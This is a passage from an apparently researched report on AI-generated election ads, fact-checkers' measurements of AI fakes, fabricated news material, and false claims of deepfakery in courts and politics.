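| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |
| November 12 | No figure | $187 million | 90% | No figure |

The first row comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the second from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The last row comes from Deck's summary of an article by Tuquero, which may have calculated the Republican share differently.

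Spending on political ads of every kind passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Ads identified as using AI accounted for about 2% of the money in October, compared with about 1% in May, if the totals for these ads and for all ads cover the same races and channels.

The rise is too large for closer attention to explain. Wesleyan's staff found the ads through news reports, searches for AI disclaimers and their own viewing. All three methods would have found more ads in 2026, when more states required disclaimers and more reporters covered the subject. But even if the 2024 count had missed 99% of the spending, the true 2024 total would have been under $5 million. Wesleyan Media Project says its 2026 totals are undercounts too.

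The reported share of ads without a disclaimer is probably also too low. Anyone can find a labelled ad by searching for the label, but an unlabelled ad is noticed only if it looks artificial or a reporter covers it. As video tools improve, fewer unlabelled ads will look artificial. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), two of the project's directors, blame a patchwork of state laws for the missing disclaimers. By October, 30 states required a disclaimer in some form.

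Cheap production can't explain most of the spending on AI ads. The average AI ad had about $620,000 behind it in October, and presumably nearly all of that paid for airtime and online placement. Using AI instead of actors and a film crew saved little by comparison. AI mainly offered speed and a wider choice of scenes, including scenes with an opponent, whom a film crew could not have got to appear in the ad.

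### Satire, attack ads and deception

Daepp and colleagues sort political uses of AI by whether the maker hides or advertises the AI, and by whether the content promotes or attacks someone. Fabricated evidence comes almost entirely from the hidden uses. Much of the AI content that campaigns and their allies released in 2026 was obviously AI-made and attacked someone.

Before the Texas primaries in March, The Texas Tribune (2026) reviewed five months of Facebook and YouTube ads from candidates for high-profile offices. It found, for example, an AI-made video of Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, Jasmine Crockett. Ken Paxton, who was challenging Cornyn for the Republican nomination, posted the video to accuse him of being too friendly with Democrats, but few viewers can have mistaken the dancing for news footage.

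Other ads were closer to the boundary. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI video of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, smiling in front of a state flag and calling "radicalised white men" the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. According to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), the committee labelled the ad as AI-generated, but there are doubts that such labels work. The group Citizens for Sanity later posted six AI videos mocking Talarico over several days. In one, according to PolitiFact, a lifelike Talarico declares that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries her children past.

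An unlabelled, realistic video of a candidate saying something he never said is fabricated evidence if its maker expects viewers to believe it. Like the Pelkey video, a clearly labelled ad is not. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes the spread of attack ads that show candidates in compromising scenes that never happened, with disclosure largely left to the campaigns.

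Wesleyan Media Project's count doesn't show how many of the 220 ads meet that test, because it covers ads that AI "generated or enhanced". An ad with an AI-made sunset counts the same as one with an invented confession. The project's staff watch for deepfakes in particular, but its September release gives no separate total for them. Nobody seems to have gone through the 2026 ads as Kapoor and Narayanan went through WIRED's list. Without such a review, the midterm figures show that American campaigns adopted AI quickly, but not whether voters saw more fabricated evidence than in 2024.

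Some campaigns have probably also replaced older methods with AI. Attack ads used actors, edited photographs and out-of-context clips long before 2022, and the Wesleyan count doesn't measure how many campaigns dropped those methods for AI. If most of them did, the number of misleading ads may have barely changed.

AI companies also sometimes publish the covert operations they detect. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping an attempt by Iranian operatives to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, adds that some legitimate outlets published the material. The count includes only what one company detected in the use of its own products, and it covers outlets worldwide rather than American voters. Ahmed's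 colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, also tested whether popular chatbots would make false election images and recognise AI-made ones. These tests demonstrate what chatbots can do and do not record actual incidents. Most of the chatbots failed to recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made them.

### Why a count of items says little about votes

An item can affect an election only if eligible voters see it, believe it, care about it and then vote differently. Suppose a fake video gets a million views, 300,000 of them from different eligible voters. If a third of those voters believe it, and one in a hundred believers votes differently as a result, the video changes 1,000 votes. Published figures usually give only the number of views. Halving the number of eligible voters reached, the share who believe the video or the share who then vote differently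 would halve the effect, and a catalogue doesn't contain those numbers.

View counts are a particularly poor measure of how much a famous fake influences voters. One of the Talarico videos had millions of views, but people share such clips to condemn them as well as to enjoy them, and many viewers live in other states. The New Hampshire robocall reached far fewer people, but all of them were in the state and two days from voting.

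Experiments can measure belief more directly. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed invented political scandals to Americans as deepfake video, as audio or as written headlines. Nearly half of the participants believed the video, but the audio and the headlines were about as convincing. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI did little to make lies more effective, though the videos were early deepfakes and current ones might be more convincing.

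Paid advertising weakens the argument that demand limits misinformation, because an advertiser with $600,000 can buy an audience for a video nobody was looking for. But the large advertising experiment described earlier suggests that an AI-made ad would have to be far more persuasive than an ordinary one to change many votes.

Comparing election results would not show whether AI ads sway voters either. Campaigns spend the most in close races, so races with many AI ads will differ from the rest before any ads run. Losing candidates' claims are also weak evidence. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who blamed a deepfake ad for part of his defeat, but losing candidates have long blamed attack ads. A campaign could measure the effect by showing an AI ad in some randomly chosen districts and a conventional version of the same attack in others, then surveying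 voters in both. Campaigns test ordinary ads this way, but they have little reason to publish the results.

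## Fact-checkers' archives and fabricated material in the news

Most of the election lists left out conventional fakes, so they can't show whether AI added to political deception or replaced photo editing and misleading clips. Fact-checkers' archives include both AI-made and conventional fakes. Snopes, an American site that has debunked rumours since the 1990s, checked false photographs long before image generators existed, and its archive now holds AI-made pictures alongside old photos with new captions. Because fact-checkers have labelled the same kinds of item for many years, their archives are the nearest thing to a long time series on fabricated material.

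The archives are better evidence of the mix of fakes than of their number. If the number of falsehoods doubles, an organisation whose fact-checkers are already busy will publish about as many checks as before. The share of checks that involve AI is therefore more useful than the number of checks.

### The record up to 2023

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) provides the best baseline. Most of the team worked at Google, and others came from fact-checking organisations. They analysed 135,838 English-language fact checks, collected from 166 websites until November 2023. Most of the fact checks were published after 2016.

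The researchers trained 83 people in India and the United States to record whether each false claim depended on an image, a video or a sound recording. If an image was still online, they also recorded how it misled people. They had to accept what the fact-checker had written, so they did not count an image as AI-generated if the fact-checker hadn't recognised it as AI.

The raters sorted the images into three overlapping groups. Context manipulations are images presented with a false claim about what they show, such as the date or place, and the images themselves are often unaltered. Content manipulations are images that someone has altered or generated. The third group is images that just display a false claim as text. Context manipulations were the most common in every period with enough data, and content manipulations were the least common.

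AI images made up a tiny share of content manipulations, the smallest group of misleading images, until about the start of 2023. By that November they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits and as pictures with altered wording, such as a changed sign. They were therefore at most about a third of content manipulations, and probably no more than a tenth of all the misleading images.

Some of the rise came from fact-checkers' own interest in AI. After a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral in March 2023, many organisations wrote separate articles about it. Dufour and colleagues calculated how many fact checks each image received, and the figure for AI images rose sharply in early 2023 before returning to about the level for ordinary edited photos. They counted each image only once when measuring the share of each type of image, so repeated articles about the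 Pope picture can't explain the rise. Fact-checkers may still have picked out AI images that they would have ignored if someone had made them in Photoshop.

The share of false claims that relied on images kept falling after AI images arrived, because the use of video was growing faster. By the end of the study, video featured in more than 60% of the false claims that used any media, but the raters examined only images in detail. The study therefore provides no baseline for AI-made video, which has improved the most since then. It also found that fake official documents, such as forged letters from public bodies, seemed to be growing more common, with spikes after the introduction of Covid tests and vaccines, though people could make these without generative AI.

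### The AI share since then

Since March 2023, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, has published the monthly share of fact-checks that involve AI-generated content. Its coordinator told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that the network sends a questionnaire to 55 fact-checking organisations every month. Usually 32 to 35 reply.

The share reached 12% in October, a record according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025). EDMO (2025) reported another record in November, and EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) covers a third in December. The October numbers below come from NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025), and the rest come from EDMO's reports.

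| Month | Fact checks | Involving AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | About 327, from the share | 20% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The share rose quickly over the winter and then fell back. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) reports that it was 15% in June, dropped in August and returned to 15% in September. That is only three percentage points higher than in October 2025, although image and video generators kept improving over that period.

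EDMO (2026) offered two explanations for an earlier fall, in April. The month had no events to match the Venezuela and Greenland crises in January, the Winter Olympics in February or the start of the Iran war. OpenAI had also discontinued Sora, its video app. If losing one popular tool lowered the share, that would be evidence against the view that demand alone limits misinformation. But the two coincided, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

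Other counts give higher shares. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports suspected AI in four of the checks the charity published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, but warns that this is not a rigorous measurement. AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026).

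These figures are hard to reconcile. Full Fact published just over 750 items in 2025, or about 63 a month, so 27 would have been more than 40% of an average month's work. October may have been unusually busy, or "suspected AI" may be a much looser category than AI-generated falsehood.

ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) classed 1,229 of 3,876 fact-checked claims from around the world (32%) as involving AI. That is about twice EDMO's September share, though much of the gap could come from differences in which claims each source collects. The Brazilian fact-checkers at Lupa analysed 1,294 checks in at least ten languages, and Agência Brasil (2026) reports that 81.2% of the AI cases dated from January 2024 to March 2026. That figure shows when the AI cases appeared, but not what share of all falsehoods they made up.

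Many of the AI items that fact-checkers find are fairly harmless. Full Fact and researchers at the University of Westminster examined 112 items seen in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* concludes that 94 of them left people with a substantially false impression, but only 46 had real potential to contribute to a specific harm such as fraud or social unrest. The sample includes false statements by chatbots, which usually aren't fabricated evidence. The full study, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), found 26 videos with suspected AI elements only in the picture and 21 with suspected AI elements in the sound, so a search for odd-looking footage would miss many of the fakes.

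Volunteers who write Community Notes on X choose which posts to address, so their notes are a useful check on professional fact-checkers. Chrysidis and colleagues classed 16.3% of the misleading image posts and 12.8% of the video posts as AI-made. Edited media accounted for 23.3% of the image posts and 9.3% of the video posts. The researchers assigned the labels with a keyword search and a language model, then checked 600 by hand and agreed with 87% to 95% of them, depending on the category. The figures average over several years in which AI content was growing, so its share by January 2026 was probably higher.

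AI images were also overrepresented among viral posts, which Chrysidis and colleagues defined as those whose total likes, reposts and replies were in the top 1% for that month. The AI share of viral image posts averaged 1.56 times the AI share of all image posts, while the same ratio for photos with false captions was 0.91. AI images may therefore have made up roughly a quarter of viral image posts. They also went uncorrected for longer, with the typical AI image receiving its first note after 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for a miscaptioned photo.

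### More fakes, or different ones?

A rising AI share of falsehoods doesn't show that the total number rose. Suppose fact-checkers found 100 falsehoods in October 2025, 12 of them made with AI, and the AI share rose to 20% by January. If AI replaced some of the other methods, the January total could still be 100, with 20 AI falsehoods and 80 others. If AI added to the same 88 conventional falsehoods, there would be 22 AI falsehoods and a total of 110.

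The same arithmetic limits how large the increase can have been. If the number of conventional falsehoods has not changed since before generative AI, an AI share of 15% means the total has grown by about 18%, and a share of 20% means it has grown by 25%. Either increase is substantial but far smaller than many people predicted. The increase would be larger if conventional falsehoods had also become more common, or if fact-checkers missed AI fakes more often than other kinds. It would be close to zero if AI had only replaced older methods.

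The Community Notes trends described earlier are weak evidence that AI added to the total. AI also hasn't displaced the misuse of genuine material. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports Full Fact's June warning that people misuse genuine information more often than they fabricate it. AI can produce a picture of exactly the event someone wants to show, which an archive may not contain. That advantage should be greatest during breaking news.

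### Two wars with Iran

Many observers saw the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 as a turning point. EDMO's *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 49 is out* reported that AI content was leading false news for the first time. EDMO's *The first AI war* contrasted the conflict with earlier crises, in which people had mostly shared old videos and miscaptioned photos. PolitiFact noticed that some fake war videos were eight-second clips joined together, the longest that Google's Veo 3 video generator could produce.

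The Israeli Internet Association studied 592 fact checks by 50 organisations in 23 countries. The Jerusalem Post reports that more than 70% of the false content was real material presented with a false time, place or framing, and about a fifth was AI-made. The AI items may have received the most views, which the study's percentages don't measure. The newspaper describes the study as one of disinformation spread by Iran, so its findings may apply less to pro-Israel accounts, which shared AI images too.

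The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Five days into the war, the BBC Verify journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh said it might already have broken the record for viral AI videos and images, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) counted 665 fact checks about the war in March, or 39% of that month's total. Some AI-made items showed an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah and Iranian officials fleeing in women's clothes. People also passed off old photos as images of destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh.

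EDMO did not publish the AI share for checks on the war alone, but its totals allow a rough estimate. If checks on other subjects in March involved AI as often as checks did in February, they would account for about 173 of the 338 AI items. The remaining 165 or so would be about a quarter of the checks on the war. The actual share must have been below half, because all 338 items would make up only half of the checks on the war, and some of them concerned Hungary's election.

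AI's share of the false material therefore seems to have grown only slightly between the two wars, from a fifth to perhaps a quarter, and the two sets of fact-checkers differ enough that it may not have grown at all. Sardarizadeh could still be right about the record, because the second war generated an enormous number of false posts of every kind, so the number of AI fakes could have risen sharply even if their share barely changed.

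Dufour and colleagues looked for a news event dominated by AI fakes and had found none by late 2023. Neither war clearly qualifies. The closest case may be the pictures of Nicolás Maduro in US custody in January 2026, which was also one of EDMO's two record months.

### How fact-checkers choose

Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, that could do harm and that they can disprove, so their archives aren't random samples. The need to disprove a claim may raise or lower the share of AI material in the archives. Videos that still carry a generator's watermark are quick to debunk and may be overrepresented. A reverse image search will often find the source of a recycled photo, but a good AI picture has no original to find, so some of the hardest AI fakes probably never reach the archives. Dufour and colleagues found that fact-checkers presented the unaltered original of a manipulated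 image less and less often in 2023, as AI images spread.

The organisations contributing to a series also change. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle contributed to EDMO's count for February 2026 but not to the one for September, while the Austrian site Mimikama did the opposite. If one organisation specialises in online hoaxes and another in politicians' speeches, replacing one with the other can move the share by a percentage point or two without any change in what people post. EDMO's share often changes by no more than that from month to month.

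Funding also affects what fact-checkers choose to check. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying American organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram. The payments had encouraged fact-checkers to look at viral pictures, so American archives from before and after the programme's end may not be comparable. Full Fact (2025) asked the British government to demand clarity from platforms that reduced their work with fact-checkers. The charity has also said that one of its biggest funders, which had helped it build AI tools for three years, abruptly changed course. *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) describes financial trouble and government obstacles across the field.

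Smaller budgets would reduce the number of checks that fact-checkers publish and could make the number of fakes appear to fall. The effect on the share of checks involving AI is less clear. An organisation with fewer staff might drop slow investigations and keep quick ones, which would raise the AI share if AI clips are quick to debunk. The share is still the best available measure, but a change of two or three percentage points from one year to the next means little.

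### Fabrications that editors published

Fact-checkers mostly examine posts by people with no editor. Fabricated material that a news organisation publishes is rarer but more serious, because readers assume that somebody checked it. Reporters were inventing material long before generative AI. The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* admitted in 2018 that its star reporter Claas Relotius had fabricated material in at least 14 articles. AI makes fabrication easier for outsiders, who can now invent both a story and the journalist who supposedly wrote it.

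The best-known case is "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelance writer. Jacob Furedi, the editor of *Dispatch* magazine, received a pitch from her about a former mining town in Colorado where people trained for death investigations. He could find no sign that the town existed, and alerted the British trade publication Press Gazette. In August 2025, Press Gazette reported that at least six outlets had removed articles under her name.

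One of them was WIRED, which had published her story about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft. Its editors grew suspicious when she couldn't provide the details they needed to pay her in the usual way. Two AI-detection tools had rated the article as probably human-written. Business Insider, which had also published her, later removed about 40 essays with suspect bylines, the Washington Post reported. Nobody has shown that AI wrote all of those essays, so they are better evidence of false identities than of AI use.

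False quotations are usually easier to expose, because the person quoted can deny them. In 2024 a reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, resigned after CJ Baker of the rival Powell Tribune contacted people the reporter had quoted. Several said they had never spoken to the reporter. One of the articles had ended with an explanation of how to structure a news story, which looked like leftover chatbot output. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article after Scott Shambaugh, a software developer, objected that he had never said the words it attributed to him. An AI tool had produced the quotations, which makes the case closer to an invented citation than to a forgery.

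In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 books did not exist, though their supposed authors did. Readers spotted the mistake, and the freelance writer admitted that he had used AI and not checked the results. Other articles in the same supplement quoted experts whom journalists could not trace. An outside company supplied the supplement, which the Philadelphia Inquirer also printed.

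Nobody seems to have counted how often news organisations publish fabricated material, with or without AI. Jenna Russell and colleagues came closest to measuring AI use systematically. They ran a detector over 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025 and estimated that around 9% were at least partly AI-written. AI-written articles can be accurate, so the 9% is not a fabrication rate, but it does show that a chatbot could have invented quotations in many articles. Most known cases of such invented quotations came to light only because a reader, a rival reporter or the person quoted happened to notice.

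AI images have also got past editors, usually because the editors were in a hurry. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes a synthetic image of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023, which coincided with a brief dip in the stock market and drew official denials. India's Republic TV reported the explosion as real. Several online outlets made the same mistake with the Maduro pictures nearly three years later. In both cases officials or fact-checkers corrected the reports quickly, because the events would have been front-page news and many people were looking for confirmation.

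Pictures that only illustrate a story get much less scrutiny. In November 2023 the Australian site Crikey reported that Adobe's stock photo library was selling AI-made images of the war in Gaza, and that some small news sites had used one without saying it was AI-made. Adobe had labelled the image correctly in its library.

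## Genuine evidence dismissed as AI-made

AI-made pictures of Maduro fooled the editors who published them. Cheap AI fakes can also lead people to doubt genuine evidence, and anyone embarrassed by a real recording has a reason to encourage that doubt. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. It can grow even if hardly anyone uses fakes, because it depends on how common people think fakes are.

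Suppose that everyone impersonated in a damaging fake recording says it is fake, and that half the people in genuine damaging recordings say the same. A viewer who thinks 1 in 100 such recordings is fake should then put the chance that a denied recording is fake at about 2%, because there would be about 50 false denials for every honest one. A viewer who has read a lot about deepfakes and thinks 20 in 100 are fake should put it at 33%, because there would be 40 false denials and 20 honest ones. Reading about deepfakes can therefore make the same denial much more believable, even if the number of fakes has not increased.

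The gain is limited because if every guilty person claims the evidence is fake, viewers learn nothing from a denial, and their estimate of the chance that it is fake falls back to the original 20%.

Denying that a recording is real costs nothing, so in the cost-benefit formula described earlier, only the penalty for a failed lie can deter a false denial. Politicians rarely face such a penalty, but people in court may have to repeat the denial under oath.

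### Denials in court

In *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the plaintiffs had a video of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, talking about the safety of Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. They made a routine request that Tesla admit the video was authentic. Tesla refused, arguing that Musk is famous and could be a target for deepfakes, according to Audrey Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. The court objected that any famous person could then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deepfake".

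Tesla only had to say that the video might be fake. Most of the other court claims take the same form, and judges have responded to them in quite different ways.

In *United States v. Martinez*, a federal case in California, the defendant claimed that some wiretap recordings had been altered or made with AI. He asked to inspect the original equipment, which he said would prove it. The court refused in 2026 because the government could authenticate the recordings under the existing rules, and the defendant could still put his theory to the jury. Daniel Capra, who drafts the federal evidence proposals, called this "less than ideal" in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, because he wants to keep unsupported claims away from juries. Without access to the equipment, a defendant whose recordings really had been altered would also find it hard to prove.

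The Iowa Supreme Court gave a firmer answer in *State v. Amyda* on October 9, 2026. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the distinctive tattoo on Max Amyda's hand. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) explains that the police never recovered the device that made the video and couldn't trace its digital history. That left a real gap in the evidence, but the defence lawyer offered only well-known examples of deepfake technology and nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this video.

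The court held that the woman's detailed testimony was enough to authenticate the video and that speculation did not raise a genuine question about its authenticity. The decision was unanimous, according to *Nyemaster Goode*, an Iowa law firm's page on LexBlog. The jury had heard the deepfake argument at trial and still convicted Amyda.

In *Burnley v. Valentin*, the Virginia dispute over a phone call, Burnley had settled a harassment case against his neighbours and the police. In June 2024 a caller giving his name as Tyrone Jackson made derogatory remarks about one of those neighbours, Walburn, to Walburn's new employer. Walburn said that the caller was Burnley and that the call broke the settlement. Burnley replied that the recording was of someone else or that AI had cloned his voice. The judge asked him to repeat the denial under oath.

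Walburn and a manager at the company gave sworn statements about the voice and how the company had received the recording. At a hearing in March 2026, Burnley asked Walburn how he had recognised the voice, and Walburn replied, "I have ears." eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026) reports that Burnley then declined to testify that he had not made the call.

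Capra criticized only the ruling's voice identification. Judge Mark Colombell also based his conclusion that Burnley was the caller on the refusal to testify and on nearly identical accusations Burnley had made to Walburn's previous employer in 2023. Those two reasons would make the conclusion fairly strong even if the voice evidence were worthless. Colombell ordered Burnley to pay Walburn's costs and reasonable legal fees under a clause in the settlement, not as a punishment for the deepfake claim.

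Even a hopeless claim of fakery can be expensive to answer. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who had sued after a fight with casino security in Nevada alleged that someone had used deepfake technology to insert speech into the footage, citing a jolt of 2.44 seconds in the casino's video. The police supplied a sworn statement from a systems administrator, the casino supplied a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the allegation. Kellner (2025), in *The End of Reality*, puts the price of a forensic expert at a few hundred dollars for hourly advice to several thousand for a project. A casino can afford that, but many parents in custody disputes can't, so a false claim of fakery may work best against someone who can't afford to disprove it.

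Mitchell, Kellner and the committee's papers mention five more cases.

| Case | What someone claimed | Support for the claim | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Reffitt* | AI might have manipulated a video of the defendant at the January 6 riot | None when the judge asked | Let the defence question an FBI agent about it |
| *United States v. Khalilian* | A recording of threats might be a deepfake | None reported | Said that a witness who knew the voice was "probably enough" |
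| *Valenti v. Dfinity* | Videos of a plaintiff's lawyer were deepfakes | An expert report | Sided with the defence |
| *United States v. Doolin* | A video could be a deepfake | None reported | Admitted the video |
| *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* | AI had manipulated police body-camera footage of an arrest | None reported | Disposed of the claims on other grounds |

Courts generally admitted the recordings, although Mitchell calls the results "staggeringly inconsistent". Judges differ more on whether a lawyer can suggest AI manipulation to a jury without any supporting evidence, as the judge in *Reffitt* allowed.

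### Doubts that judges raised themselves

The hardest case to classify is *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, in which New York's highest court excluded videos that seemed to show sexual abuse of a teenage girl. The mother's former boyfriend appeared in the videos, and the county accused the mother of failing to protect the girl. Nobody used the word "deepfake" at the original hearing. The mother and the former boyfriend objected only that the county hadn't properly authenticated the videos.

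The videos came from the computer of a man in Syracuse whom the FBI was investigating over child pornography. He told an agent that he had hacked into the family's security camera. The man did not testify, and the police found the clips about two and a half years after their timestamps. The county relied on the FBI agent, the mother's identification of the two people in screenshots, and an investigator who said the living room matched. The agent said "No" when asked whether he had seen anything that suggested tampering, but nobody asked whether he had looked for it or knew how to.

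Chief Judge Wilson (2026), in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, relied mainly on a 1999 decision about a video of a grocery store robbery, which held that a police officer's testimony that the store's layout matched was not enough to authenticate the video. Wilson thought the new videos had even less support, and added that deepfakes had made matching of this kind "more suspect". The majority dismissed the county's case, which had no other evidence of abuse.

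The decision might therefore have come out the same way in 2010, so it isn't clear evidence of a liar's dividend. The dissenters, however, expected it to create one. Judge Shirley Troutman predicted that once an opponent merely suggested that a video might be a deepfake, the other side would have to disprove it. According to amNY's *Child abuse ruling splits state high court*, Judge Madeline Singas pointed to the limits of AI in 2019, when the events took place. Wilson called this irrelevant because the county had to show that its videos were reliable. He added that the tools to make realistic fakes were widely available by 2022, when the police obtained the videos.

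*In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards* (Daley, 2026) reports that some defence lawyers called the ruling a "clarion call" that required a change in tactics. An increase in challenges in New York after February 2026 could therefore result from the ruling rather than from any change in the technology.

In July 2026, a dissenting judge on a federal appeals court came closer to New York's position. The disputed evidence in the Eighth Circuit case, *United States v. Belt*, was home security footage with several gaps, the longest more than 22 minutes. It did not show the car running over the victim. A relative of a potential suspect had supplied it, and no witness explained the camera or the gaps. The court declined to rehear the case, but the dissenting judge wrote that courts should be "more stringent" because of advances in AI video. The gaps are a good reason for doubt even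 without AI, since anyone can cut a video with ordinary software.

### Ten claims and one proven fake

Excluding *M.S.* and *Belt*, someone suggested in ten of these cases that AI might have made or altered a recording. No court concluded that it had. The same sources contain one proven AI fake, the *Mendones* videos. In a talk summarised in Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford likewise said that deepfakes had yet to reach the federal courts at any real scale, but that the predicted liar's dividend had appeared and judges were rejecting claims that genuine evidence was fake.

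The ratio of ten to one probably exaggerates the difference, because a judge usually has to answer a denial on the record, while a successful fake leaves no record. Several denials also failed only because nobody supported them, which doesn't prove that the recordings were genuine. In *Burnley* and *DeMissie* the judges looked at evidence and rejected the allegation, but in *Martinez* nobody outside the government examined the equipment.

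Ten cases is also a small number across several years and both state and federal courts. The survey of federal judges found at most 28 challenges in two years among 929 judges. Even if all of them were lies, false claims of AI fakery were rare in federal courts through 2025.

It is harder to tell whether such claims are becoming more common. Capra had written in earlier memos that he knew of no reported cases raising the issue, and in April 2026 he listed seven rulings. But the *Reffitt* dispute dates from 2022 and the *Huang* dispute from 2023. Many arguments about evidence happen orally during trial and never reach a published opinion, so some of the apparent rise may come from judges writing more about the subject.

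Even if a judge rejects a claim that genuine evidence is fake, the claim could still influence jurors. Pfefferkorn worries about a related problem with cameras that attach a cryptographic record of a picture's origin. Once jurors have heard of such records, a lawyer could urge them to distrust any picture without one. She cites a $9,000 camera with this feature, but most people who film an assault or an accident will be using an ordinary phone.

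### Experiments on politicians who cry fake

The best measurements of the liar's dividend come from politics. For *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. The experiments used real scandals in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was in office or running for office.

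Some participants read about the scandal, and others watched the video. In four of the studies, they then saw either no response from the politician or an invented reply that called the story fake. One version suggested that people can't know what is true any more. The other blamed political opponents and was meant to rally supporters. Participants then said whether they would support the politician, defend him against critics, vote for him or donate to him, and the researchers combined the four answers into an index.

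The table shows the gain in support compared with saying nothing. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. Researchers in this field usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| How participants learned of the scandal | Reply that played on uncertainty | Reply that blamed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four studies combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
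| Video, February 2021 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant gain | 0.14 |

In the first study, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either denial. The denials also worked on supporters of the opposing party, although less well. In the final study, 44% of those who saw no reply believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw the two denials. Earlier studies, which asked a vaguer question, found no clear effect on belief. Some people may therefore reward a politician for fighting back without believing the denial.

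Calling a video a deepfake mostly failed, which is surprising if deepfakes are the source of the liar's dividend. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people trust what they can see, but they also acknowledge that the politician's replies differed. He denied the story after a text report, while after a video he claimed that someone had made a deepfake, which is a more specific accusation and perhaps harder to believe.

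The only gain for video appeared in the later study, an exact repeat of the first. Growing awareness of deepfakes might explain it, since the share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. The gain could also come from the timing, just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high, or from the use of a different survey company. Both video studies took place before the public had access to convincing AI video, and viewers who have since been fooled by such a video might respond very differently.

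The third study tested whether calling a story fake works better than an ordinary denial. Its 2,996 participants saw the politician apologise, flatly deny the story, or deny it while saying that misinformation is everywhere. The misinformation claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the flat denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by the reported significance level, the true advantage over the flat denial could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.15. The experiment used only text, so it doesn't measure what a politician gains by blaming AI. It leaves open the possibility that most of the liar's dividend is the benefit of denial itself.

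In a separate experiment, fact-checking eliminated the politician's gain. That is encouraging for cases in which someone can prove a recording genuine before people make up their minds, but there may not be time to do so when a recording is released two days before a vote.

### Politicians who have done it

Politicians dismissed evidence as fake before cheap generative AI existed. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said that tapes of him insulting women and Black people were "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. The same year, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered questions about police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days".

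In more recent denials, people have blamed AI directly. In August 2024 Donald Trump said a photo of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-made, though thousands of people had been there and journalists had filmed them. In September 2025 he suggested AI had produced a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window, after his own officials had said it showed maintenance work. Both denials were weak because anyone could easily find other evidence to check them against.

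The accusation can also come from a politician's opponents. In Gabon, a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. Nobody proved that the video was fake. Sex videos that appeared to show a Malaysian deputy minister and a Brazilian governor are harder to classify, because people still disagree about whether they were real. A count of false denials would have to exclude such cases or guess whether the videos were real.

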